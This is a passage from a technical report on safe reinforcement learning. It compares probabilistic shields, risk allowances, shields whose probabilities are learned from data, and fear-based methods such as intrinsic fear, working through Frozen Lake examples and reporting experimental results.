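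On the standard lake, this rule is too strict where the agent is safe and too lenient where it is in danger. In the top row, the lowest risk is zero, so for any k above zero the shield allows only zero-risk actions and the agent can never leave the row. On square 6, the lowest risk is about 39%, so with k = 1/2 the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 79%. That includes Up and Down, each of which leads into a hole at least two times in three. An absolute threshold with a least-risk fallback would allow only Left and Right there.

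### What no shield can do

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's chance of an unsafe event within a chosen limit, whatever the agent proposes, and would never change a policy that already stays within that limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this is impossible in general. An absolute shield meets both requirements if the limit is zero, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states where no shield can meet both.

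In their example, the probability of a fatal outcome may not exceed 0.5. A random first step takes the agent to room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms is fatal half the time, so it stays within the limit. Choosing the fatal action in both rooms is always fatal, so a policy that does this exceeds the limit.

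Suppose the agent is in room A and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that stays within the limit because it would have been safe in room B. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action in room B, or an agent that proposes it in both rooms will exceed the limit. But then the shield interferes with an agent that proposes the fatal action only in room B. The right decision in room A depends on what the agent would have done in room B, which the shield can't observe.

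A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running total of incurred risk, which for an agent that doesn't randomise is

incurred risk = Σ Pr(path so far) · [risk(s, a) − β(s)]

The sum includes the agent's choices so far and the one it now proposes. Once the total would exceed the limit minus the value of β at the start, the shield allows only the safest actions. The shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it can allow policies that exceed it.

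In Frozen Lake, for example, the optimistic shield with a 5% limit would never interfere with the policy under which the agent falls in 17.6% of episodes. This is because the shield adds up risk only along the path the agent took, while the true risk is the sum over all possible paths. Each choice of Left at the start adds 1/84 times the probability of the path so far. That probability shrinks by at least a third before the agent next chooses an action on the start square, so the total on any single path never exceeds 3/84, or about 3.6%.

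The pessimistic shield uses the worst-case risk for the other paths and allows risky actions only after the agent has earned enough credit by choosing safer ones. This guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but it allows very few actions. On the standard lake, the agent could never earn credit in the top row, because even after choosing Up it could still act in a way that made a fall certain. It would therefore stay in the top row under any limit below 1. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as an absolute shield.

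Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They guarantee that the limit is met, and they can't allow any more policies without breaking it. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action in room A and blocks it in room B, and another does the opposite. A shield can also split the risk, for instance by allowing the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 in room A and up to 0.7 in room B. All of these shields are equally valid, so someone has to decide where the agent may take risks.

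Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they build one from a log of the agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through the log one proposed action at a time. They add the action, together with the history that led to it, if even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would meet the limit. The order of the log affects the result, because adding one action early can leave too little allowable risk to add a more useful one later.

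The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. Adding actions during an episode can break the guarantee, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task. Each task had three agents and three limits, for a total of 36 combinations. The relative shield blocked every risky action, since zero risk was possible from the start in all four tasks. They also tried an additive version, which uses the difference from the lowest risk instead of the ratio. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power management task, it let a greedy agent fail with probability 47.9% under a 1% limit.

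The shields built from logs always met the limit, and were usually the most permissive of those that did. In the corridor with a limit of 10%, such a shield allowed about 20% of the greedy agent's choices and reached the limit, while an absolute shield allowed 2%. In most cases, the shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. They need an exact model, including the slip probabilities, as well as the logs.

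### Carrying a risk allowance

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues secure the limit in a different way, by making the agent plan how to spend its risk. They add a number q to each state, which is the highest chance of a future unsafe event that the agent may still run. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole episode. With each action, the agent also has to assign an allowance q′(s′) to every state where it might land. These allowances must satisfy two conditions:

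Σ P(s, a, s′) q′(s′) ≤ q  and  q′(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The first condition means that the average allowance can't grow. The second ensures that the agent can always stay within its allowance, because no policy can get the risk below β. An unsafe state needs an allowance of 1, because β is 1 there. If the average starts at 0.05 and never grows, the agent ends up in an unsafe state with probability at most 0.05. This bound holds for any policy the agent tries behind the shield, so it holds both during and after training.

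On the standard lake with a limit of 5%, the agent could choose Left with probability 0.85 and Up with probability 0.15 on its first move. It could assign an allowance of 3/17 to square 4 and zero to the other squares where it might land. It reaches square 4 with probability 0.85/3, so the average allowance is (0.85/3) × (3/17) = 0.05, which equals the limit.

If the agent lands on square 4, it has enough allowance to follow the policy that reaches the goal most often, including any returns to the top row. If it lands anywhere else, it has no allowance left and must choose Up for the rest of the episode. Overall, it falls in 5% of episodes and reaches the goal in about 23%, the most any policy can achieve within this limit. An ordinary threshold shield can't enforce this, because it treats the start square the same way every time. Here, the agent may choose Left on the start square if it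 has come back from square 4, but not if it has no allowance left.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. In the two-room example, the agent would have to assign its allowances before knowing which room it will enter. The fatal action in room A needs an allowance of 1, which leaves nothing for room B. The shield therefore has access to the agent's plan for both rooms, which an ordinary shield does not. But the agent has to learn how to divide its risk as well as how to act. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β is exact, the best policy behind their shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit.

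They tested the shield with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared it with PPO on its own and with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two algorithms that learn to keep an expected cost below a limit. Four of the six test environments were slippery grids, where an action sometimes moved the agent in a random other direction:

| Environment | Grid | Slip probability | Limit on unsafe events | Training steps |
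|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bomb 1 | 9 × 9 | 0.1 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 2 | 15 × 15 | 0.1 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge 1 and 2 | 20 × 20 | 0.04 | 1% | 200,000 each |

The unsafe states were bombs in the first two environments and lava in the bridge environments. In all four, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned a reward close to the maximum of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety constraint but earned much less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may converge slowly when the limit is strict.

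The shielded agent had a big advantage, though, because its β values came from the true slip probabilities, while the other algorithms had to learn about the danger from experience. The comparison shows how valuable a correct model is, but not which method would do best without one. The shield also slowed learning somewhat, especially in the bridge environments. Unshielded PPO learned almost immediately to go straight up past the lava, while the shielded agent had to find a safer route.

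### What happened in tests with threshold shields

Pranger and Könighofer tested an ordinary threshold shield on a slippery cliff, where the agent had to reach a goal without sliding into lava. On slippery tiles, the agent slipped north or south with probability 0.1, depending on which way the tile sloped. They trained agents with a shield at δ = 0.01, with a shield at δ = 0.001, and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava.

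Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava. The shielded agents reached a high reward early in training and slid into the lava only a few times. These few slides are expected, since both thresholds allow some risk at every step. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

On the mild ice in "Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning", where the agent slips with probability 0.05, the shield had a risk threshold of 0.075 and no limit on how far ahead it looked. It blocked actions even slightly above the threshold, such as a move north with a risk of about 0.08. With the shield, the agent no longer stayed near the start, because it could explore near the holes without learning from repeated falls which moves were too dangerous. The paper notes that the slips still rule out complete safety.

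Computing a shield for such maps on a laptop took 0.15 seconds on average for a 5 × 5 grid and about 15 seconds for a 50 × 50 grid.

The same paper also shows that a shield depends on an accurate model. In a simulated three-lane highway where the car could change speed, the shield had a threshold of zero, so the car should never have crashed. It still crashed a few times during training because the model didn't match the simulator exactly.

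### Removing the shield when the agent can't see everything

The shields so far have had access to the agent's exact state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that can't observe their exact state. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. It allows an action only if a policy still exists that avoids every unsafe state with certainty and eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, whichever of the possible states is the real one.

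Since this shield allows no risk, it only needs to know which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. In the standard Frozen Lake, no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal without falling, so this shield would have no action to allow at the start.

Carr and colleagues tested a shield on six grid tasks, including a maze with traps where the agent didn't know exactly how far each move would take it. In that maze, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shield helped much less in a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely.

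They also tried removing the shield after the agent had learned with it for 1,000 episodes. They either switched it off suddenly or phased it out, applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks for REINFORCE, a basic deep reinforcement learning algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes. Each episode could have at most one violation.

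| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual phase-out | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the agent still made many unsafe choices that the shield had blocked. It had learned good routes but had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions. During the gradual phase-out, it occasionally experienced these consequences while the shield still prevented most of them.

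The figure of 27 is partly due to the shield staying partly active for longer. The difference after learning, 5 violations compared with 502, is better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid the danger on its own. But it still wasn't completely safe, and only the agents that kept the shield had no violations.

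## What can a shield do when the slip probabilities must be learned?

A designer often knows where a move can take the agent but not how often it will go there. The Frozen Lake map, for example, shows that Down on square 4 can end in a hole, but not whether this happens one time in three or one time in thirty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Astrid Brorholt and colleagues, addresses this case. The designer supplies the transition graph, which lists the possible next states after each action, and a program estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience.

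### Updating the shield during training

Training repeats four steps:

1. Estimate every transition probability from the counts so far.
2. Compute a shield from these estimates.
3. Let the agent learn behind this shield for 1,000 episodes, using ordinary Q-learning.
4. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and return to step 1.

The first shield is built without data. Later shields improve as the agent learns, and the agent keeps its Q-table from one round to the next. Updating the shield can still lower the agent's reward, because the new shield allows different actions. In three of the five test environments, the reward dropped after the first update and then recovered.

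By default, the shield looks 100 steps ahead with a threshold of δ = 0.05, and its fallback allows every action whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest.

### Three ways to estimate a slip

The simplest estimate is the share of tries that ended in a given next state. Brorholt and colleagues smooth this share by adding nine imaginary observations of each possible next state. The result is still a single number that doesn't show whether it came from ten tries or ten thousand, so a shield that uses it can't account for the uncertainty.

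A range can. An MDP with ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an interval MDP. One way to get a range with a guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an observed average can stray from the true one. If the agent has tried an action N times, the range extends this far on either side of the observed share:

√( ln(2/m) / (2N) )

Here m is the chance we accept that this one range misses the true probability. Frozen Lake has 128 transitions with uncertain probabilities. For all 128 ranges to be right with probability at least 90%, m has to be 0.1/128, or about 0.0008. After 100 tries, the range extends about 0.20 either way. If 33 of those tries ended in a hole, the range for the chance of falling is 13% to 53%.

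The default method in the paper is a linearly updated range. It starts from a prior range and gives it the weight of a few earlier tries. If an outcome occurred k times in N new tries, and the data are consistent with the old range, the update is

new limit = (10 · old limit + k) / (10 + N)

for both the lower and the upper limit. If the data contradict the old range, the weight drops from 10 to 5, so the old range has less influence. Starting from a range of almost 0 to 1, the same 33 falls in 100 tries give a range of 30% to 39%. This is much narrower than Hoeffding's range, but it has no guarantee of containing the true probability.

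The difference matters most for rare slips. Suppose that an action has three possible outcomes, one of them a fall, and that the agent never falls when it tries the action:

| Method | Estimate after 33 falls in 100 tries | Tries without a fall before the estimate or upper limit reaches 5% | Guarantee for a finite number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number, smoothed | 33% | 153 | No |
| Linearly updated range | 30% to 39% | 190 | No |
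| Hoeffding range | 13% to 53% | 1,570 | Yes |

All three methods converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough. But the Hoeffding ranges sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to accept any action under its threshold. In "antlion", an ant has to get around a predator and slips towards it more often the closer it gets. An agent using the smoothed single number hardly left the area around the start, possibly because the smoothing initially makes a slip look as likely as the intended move.

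### Cautious and optimistic shields

Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper limit and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower limit and allows it. To compute cautious risks for a whole map, the program solves

β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′)

where P can be any set of probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The agent picks the safest action, and then the ice is as bad as the data allow. The optimistic version replaces the max with a min. The default shield is cautious.

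Frozen Lake, which Brorholt and colleagues didn't test, shows how caution can go wrong. Before the agent has any data, every range runs from almost 0 to 1. A cautious shield therefore treats Left at the start as almost certain to lead the agent through squares 4, 8, 9, 10 and 6 into a hole, although the true risk is only 1/84. The shield would allow only Up in the top row, and the agent would never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

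For this reason, Brorholt and colleagues let random exploration bypass the shield. The agent picks an action at random with probability 0.05, and this can be an action the shield blocks. When they instead limited the random choices to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield allowed one route to the goal, and in two environments it missed better routes.

This solution makes training unsafe, however reliable the estimates of the slip probabilities are. In a 100-step episode, the agent makes about five random moves without protection. If it otherwise stayed in the top row of Frozen Lake, these moves would give it about a 70% chance of leaving the row, often straight into a hole.

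### What happened in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues compared 21 configurations in five simulated environments and ran each 100 times. They also trained an unshielded agent that received a penalty for unsafe events and an agent with an oracle shield. They used the true model to calculate the unsafe percentages below, which are the probabilities that an episode under the final policy is unsafe.

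In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but can lead to an unsafe state. The unshielded agent earned 9.57 on average and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With the default learned shield, the agent was unsafe in 0.0% of episodes but earned only 5.12 on average.

In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. With the oracle shield, which knows the slip probabilities, it earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With the learned shield, it was unsafe in about 4% of episodes but earned only 8.27. Having to learn the probabilities therefore reduced the reward by more than half at roughly the same level of safety.

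In most environments, agents with the learned shield had about as many unsafe episodes during training as agents with the oracle shield. The unshielded agents generally had more, especially in crossroads and gravity.

The results also depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
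|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead did no better than one that looked six steps ahead. Most of the danger on the risky road must come near the end, since the shield would otherwise have detected it. The agent had already chosen its road by the time the danger was within 75 steps. A designer who doesn't know how late a danger can appear can't easily tell whether 100 steps is enough either.

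Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help. When the shield changed every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the unsafe share in gravity fell from 8.2% to 0.0%, but the reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32. In antlion, the more frequent updates made both the reward and the unsafe share worse.

Cautious estimates didn't always lead to safer policies. In the aircraft environment, where the agent must keep away from a plane that changes altitude at random, the default shield left 8.3% of episodes unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found an imperfect route and flew it often, which narrowed the probability range estimated for that route. Routes it had hardly tried kept wide ranges, so they looked more dangerous.

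Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 flights on the familiar route were unsafe, and that the agent has tried another route 20 times without trouble. The linearly updated upper limits are about 9% for the familiar route and 33% for the other. Both exceed 5%, so the fallback allows only the familiar route, and the agent learns nothing more about the better one. An optimistic shield would allow only the other route, because its lower limit is almost 0%, while the familiar route's is about 8%.

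### A guarantee from samples collected in advance

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two jobs. They first collect samples to estimate the slip probabilities, then build one shield and keep it in place for all of the training. The shield is a cautious version of the earlier one with a risk allowance q, and the allowances for the next states must now satisfy

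max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) q′(s′) ≤ q  and  q′(s′) ≥ β(s′)

Here β is the cautious risk from the interval MDP. The average allowance can't grow even if the slip probabilities are as bad as their ranges permit. If all the true probabilities lie within their ranges, every policy the agent tries behind the shield provably keeps the probability of an unsafe event within the designer's limit.

The guarantee thus involves two probabilities. With a limit of 5% and ranges at 95% confidence, there is a 95% chance that the ranges contain the true slip probabilities, and in that case at most 5% of episodes are unsafe on average. Otherwise, the proof does not limit how often the agent fails.

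For rare events, their ranges also narrow with fewer tries than Hoeffding's. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, calculated from the exact distribution of yes-or-no counts. On Frozen Lake, 167 tries without a fall would bring the upper limit down to 5%, at 95% confidence for the whole map. Hoeffding's inequality would take 1,570 tries to do the same, even at 90% confidence.

The designer also has to know the transition graph or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without one of these, no amount of data can rule out a transition that hasn't happened yet. If every possible transition on a 16-square map has a probability of at least 5%, the method needs 208 samples of an action that keeps leading to the same square before it can rule out any other outcome at this confidence level.

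In the experiments, a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state before any shield existed. Sampling dangerous actions is harmless in a simulator, but not on a real machine. On the standard Frozen Lake, 1,000 samples of each of the 44 pairs of square and action would take 44,000 moves before the shield's guarantee began, and on average 9,000 of those moves would end in a hole. Existing data could replace the simulator, but they would have to cover the dangerous actions too, or the shield would have to treat those actions as very risky.

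Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media streaming task, the colour bomb grid and Pac-Man. The robust shields met the required safety level in every setting where the program could build them. With few samples, they restricted the agent so much that it earned less reward, and on a slippery Pac-Man map the program sometimes couldn't build one because no policy was provably safe enough. With more samples, the rewards approached those of an agent with an oracle shield.

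Agents using a shield based on single-number estimates of the slip probabilities often earned high rewards with little data, but they frequently missed the required safety level at small and medium sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. An agent that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of getting through 15 without a failure, so these tests are weaker support for the robust shields than the proof is.

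### Learning which transitions are possible

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn a complete safety model from records of the agent's episodes, without assuming that the designer knows the transition graph. Their program first arranges the records in a tree, where each branch is a different history. It then merges points in the tree whose futures look statistically similar, which turns the tree into an MDP. After every 1,000 episodes, it learns a new model from all the records and computes a new shield.

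The model uses only the type of ground and the directions of any pits next to the agent, not the agent's exact position. Experience in one place can therefore improve the estimates for another that looks the same and leads to similar futures.

During training, the model treats an unexplored action as leaving the agent in place. The shield allows such actions, so the agent can explore, but there is no guarantee against the first fall or against errors in the model. The final shield instead treats unexplored actions as unsafe.

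Tappler and colleagues ran Q-learning on 24 slippery grids, with 30 repetitions of 30,000 episodes each. Entering a pit counted as an unsafe event and ended the episode. On the "zigzag" grids, where pits lie close to the direct route, the shield made almost no difference on the three smallest maps. On the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. Agents began to fall into pits less often at about the same time as they started reaching the goal.

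On the two largest zigzag maps, the unshielded agents couldn't reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. But in the early episodes, shielded agents fell into pits about as often as unshielded ones, because their shields had little data. On a second type of map, "slippery shortcuts", the pits were farther from the best routes, and the shield hardly changed the number of falls at any map size.

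Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, also learn a model by merging similar histories, but their model has no probabilities. They treat the task as a game in which the agent moves, then the environment moves, and the two moves determine the result. A slip fits into this model only if the program can observe it as a move by the environment. The shield blocks an action if any known reply by the environment would leave the agent unable to avoid an unsafe state. With a complete model, the shield would therefore be as strict as an absolute shield.

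Actions with unknown results count as safe here too. To avoid blocking good actions on too little evidence, the program merges two histories only if it has recorded matching continuations that are long enough. Waga and colleagues prove that the agent is safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. The model reaches that coverage only in the limit, after enough exploration, so the proof doesn't bound the number of unsafe events before then.

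Waga and colleagues counted the training episodes with at least one unsafe event and averaged the counts over 30 runs. In a car racing task, where the unsafe event was spinning off the road, the shield reduced these episodes by about 77%. In a small grid with a second robot that moved at random, it reduced them by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623 over 100,000 training steps. The final policies in that grid were also slightly worse, avoiding collisions in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield extended its warnings to situations that weren't dangerous and so prevented useful exploration.

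A shield can also learn from failures without a model of where actions lead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether an action will cause an unsafe state on the next step. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to propose another action, but after too many rejections it takes the first action it proposed. They report fewer failures in training than for agents that only received penalties, but the method doesn't guarantee safety. In two of their four tasks, the limit on predicted risk was 1.00, so the shield could block an action only if the forest predicted certain failure.

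When observations are images, even listing the possible states is impractical. Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli (2023) instead estimate risk with a latent model, a neural network that compresses observations into a smaller set of numbers and predicts how these will change. The shield simulates many possible futures in this model and checks how many are unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note in their work on robust shields that methods like this generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. The simulated futures may not include a kind of slip that was absent from the network's training data.

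### Learning the risk directly

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method for constrained MDPs that uses no transition model. A neural network, the cost critic, learns to predict the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent has a cost budget, much like the risk allowance above, and the shield uses the critic to check whether the agent's plan fits the budget.

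If the plan is too expensive, the shield sometimes replaces it with the action that the critic considers safest. Suppose the plan has an expected cost of t, the safest action has a cost of b, and the budget is x. Ignoring discounting, the shield chooses the safest action with probability

λ = (t − x) / (t − b)

For example, when t = 8, b = 2 and x = 5, it chooses the safest action half the time, which lowers the expected cost to 5.

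This shield is only as reliable as its critic. If the critic's largest error for any state and action is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20. The bound holds for both random and deterministic environments, but it is loose early in training, when the critic is still poor. A second theorem shows that the shield doesn't rule out the best policy as the critic's error goes to zero. That proof covers only deterministic environments, so when actions can slip, the shield may reduce the agent's reward even if the critic is perfect.

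Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10, running each task three times. In two tasks where a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. In two tasks where a robot circled inside a boundary, the average cost stayed below the limit after a few steps. The results were less clear when robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. With the simpler robot, ProSh's average cost moved below the limit, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still class every method as unsafe except one that earned almost no reward. Because these costs are averages, even a run that stayed below the limit could include many unsafe steps.

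The most recent of these methods looks at whole manoeuvres instead of single steps. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, let the agent choose between options, which are fixed routines such as "drive to the next junction on the left". Hand-written rules give the probability that each single step is safe, based on what is in the neighbouring squares. A critic then learns the probability that the whole option will be safe. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

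(safety of this step) × (1 if the option has ended, otherwise the estimate for the next state)

The critic doesn't need to be given the slip probabilities, because frequent slips affect its estimates more often than rare ones. Ascari and colleagues prove that repeating the exact version of this calculation leads to a single correct answer if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. But this result doesn't limit the number of unsafe events while the critic is learning.

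The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so it doesn't block options either. If the agent is equally likely to choose an option that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe, the shield makes it choose the safer one 90% of the time. This reduces the chance of an unsafe event from 50% to 18%, whereas a shield that always chose the safer option would reduce it to 10%.

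On one of the two test maps, the agent slipped with probability 0.3 at each step, repeating its previous move instead of the one it had chosen. In half of the episodes, pedestrians stood on the shortest route. A shield that checks only the next step lets the agent drive right up to them, and a slip can then carry it forward when it tries to stop or turn. Each unsafe event ended the episode, and training lasted 500,000 steps. With a critic that learned during training, option shielding led to 75% fewer unsafe events than the one-step shield, and 80% fewer than a method that learned to keep the expected cost below a limit.

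The cost-limit method averaged 77 unsafe events over three tuning runs on this map, so about 15 probably remained after an 80% reduction. On the larger map, which had no slips, the same method had 773 in tuning, and option shielding reduced unsafe events by 83%, to perhaps 130. Ascari and colleagues also trained the critic in advance, which nearly eliminated unsafe events on both maps, with a 99% reduction on the slippery one compared with the cost-limit method. But they don't report how many unsafe events occurred while they were collecting the data for this earlier training.

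## What do fear-based methods do, and do they protect the agent while it learns?

Most fear-based methods change how the agent values its actions, so that dangerous ones rank lower but remain available. A shield, by contrast, intervenes when the agent proposes an action that is too risky. Researchers use the word "fear" for several mechanisms, from a table of worst outcomes to a safety margin around known holes, without implying that the agent feels anything.

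How well a fear-based method protects the agent during learning depends largely on where the fear comes from. If the fear comes from the agent's own accidents, the method can prevent repeats but not the first accident.

| Mechanism | Effect of high fear | Needs earlier harm? | Random slips or outcomes tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-outcome values | Lowers the action's value | Yes | One action did harm 5% of the time |
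| Intrinsic fear | Lowers the action's value | Yes | Noisy moves in one toy task |
| Separate fear memory | Favours withdrawal | Yes | 10% slips |
| Fear from examples | Lowers the reward | Not the agent's own | No slips |
| Fear-triggered takeover | An expert takes control, and the value falls | Not always | No slippery ground |
| Fear Field | Blocks actions | Not always | Longer moves, but not random ones |

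### Remembering the worst outcome

Q-learning averages over outcomes, so many small successes can hide a rare disaster. Malfaz and Salichs, in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, add a second table, Q_worst, that keeps the worst result so far for each action in each state. This table follows Heger's pessimistic rule, but Malfaz and Salichs soften it by blending the two tables:

Q_fear(s, a) = d · Q(s, a) + (1 − d) · Q_worst(s, a)

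The agent uses the blend only if the worst value is at or below a set limit, and otherwise uses the ordinary Q-value. The daring factor d ranges from 0, where the agent judges risky actions only by their worst outcomes, to 1, where it ignores those outcomes. (Malfaz and Salichs write this factor as β, which already stands for the lowest possible risk in this report.)

Suppose a shortcut usually pays 8, but one time in 20 the agent slips and loses 12. The average is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 12 = 7, so a Q-learning agent prefers the shortcut to a safe route that pays 5. The blended value is 7d − 12(1 − d), so an agent that uses it avoids the shortcut whenever d is below about 0.89. Making the slip 50 times rarer, or one time in 1,000, raises the average to 7.98 but only lowers this threshold to about 0.85. However, the agent would take the shortcut 1,000 times on average before its first slip, and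 until then it would have no experience of the loss to make it avoid the shortcut.

On Frozen Lake, this rule can keep the agent at the start. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a fall, with no discounting or time limit. At the start, Left has an average value of 14/17 − 3/17 = 11/17. Up has the same average value, because the agent can still choose Left later. But Left can eventually lead into a hole, so after enough falls its worst value is −1, while the worst value of Up is 0. Any daring factor below 1 then makes the agent prefer Up, so it never leaves the start. With discounting, a sufficiently daring agent could still leave.

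Malfaz and Salichs tested the method in a text-based virtual world, where an agent had to manage its hunger, thirst and weakness. Food, water and medicine each satisfied one need. An elixir satisfied all three 95% of the time, but otherwise acted as a poison and made all three worse. The agent learned for 45,000 steps. Malfaz and Salichs then switched learning off and lowered the daring factor every 5,000 steps:

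| Daring factor | Drinks of elixir | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.8, the agent chose food when hungry but still sometimes drank the elixir when thirsty. These numbers come from a single run, so the small differences in poisonings mean little. The drop to zero drinks is clearer evidence that the rule changed the agent's choices.

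But the agent used the fear values only after the 45,000 learning steps. While learning, it explored with ordinary Q-values and poisoned itself repeatedly. The experiment shows how to make a trained agent more careful. A designer can do this without retraining the agent, because neither table depends on the daring factor.

### Why a neural network forgets its accidents

A Q-table keeps its entry for a dangerous action until the agent tries that action again. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network, and each update can change its estimates for any state. The network trains on a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past steps. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps and the agent goes that long without an accident, no accident remains in it. The estimates for dangerous states can then drift upwards until the agent returns to those states. A larger penalty doesn't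 prevent this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) train a second neural network, the fear model F, to tell dangerous states from safe ones. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program copies the states from the last few steps into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. The number of steps copied into the danger buffer is called the fear radius. Half of F's training examples always come from the danger buffer, however long ago the last accident was.

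The DQN then learns towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F(s′) is a score between 0 and 1, and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ = 0.5 and the next state has a score of 0.8, the target falls by 0.4. If the next state is a catastrophe, the target is simply r − λ. The program raises λ gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of an imminent catastrophe, but training on equal numbers of states from shortly before an accident and other states inflates it. Suppose 1% of all recorded states came shortly before an accident. A state that leads to an accident on 1% of visits is equally common in both halves of the training data, so an ideal fear model would score it 0.5. A state that leads to an accident on 10% of visits would score about 0.92. The model can rank states correctly, but the penalty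 for a rare slip is far out of proportion to its probability.

### What intrinsic fear achieved

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the forgetting. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so about one move in six goes the wrong way.

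The ordinary DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but later started always moving right and fell again. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ordinary DQN settled into a constant failure rate. With a fear radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the runs with many failures, the fear model gave a warning only during the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20, and the agents with the fear model did far better than the ordinary DQN.

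A DQN that was shown its past catastrophes more often, but had no fear model, did no better than the ordinary DQN. The agent also seemed to need a warning about the states leading up to a catastrophe.

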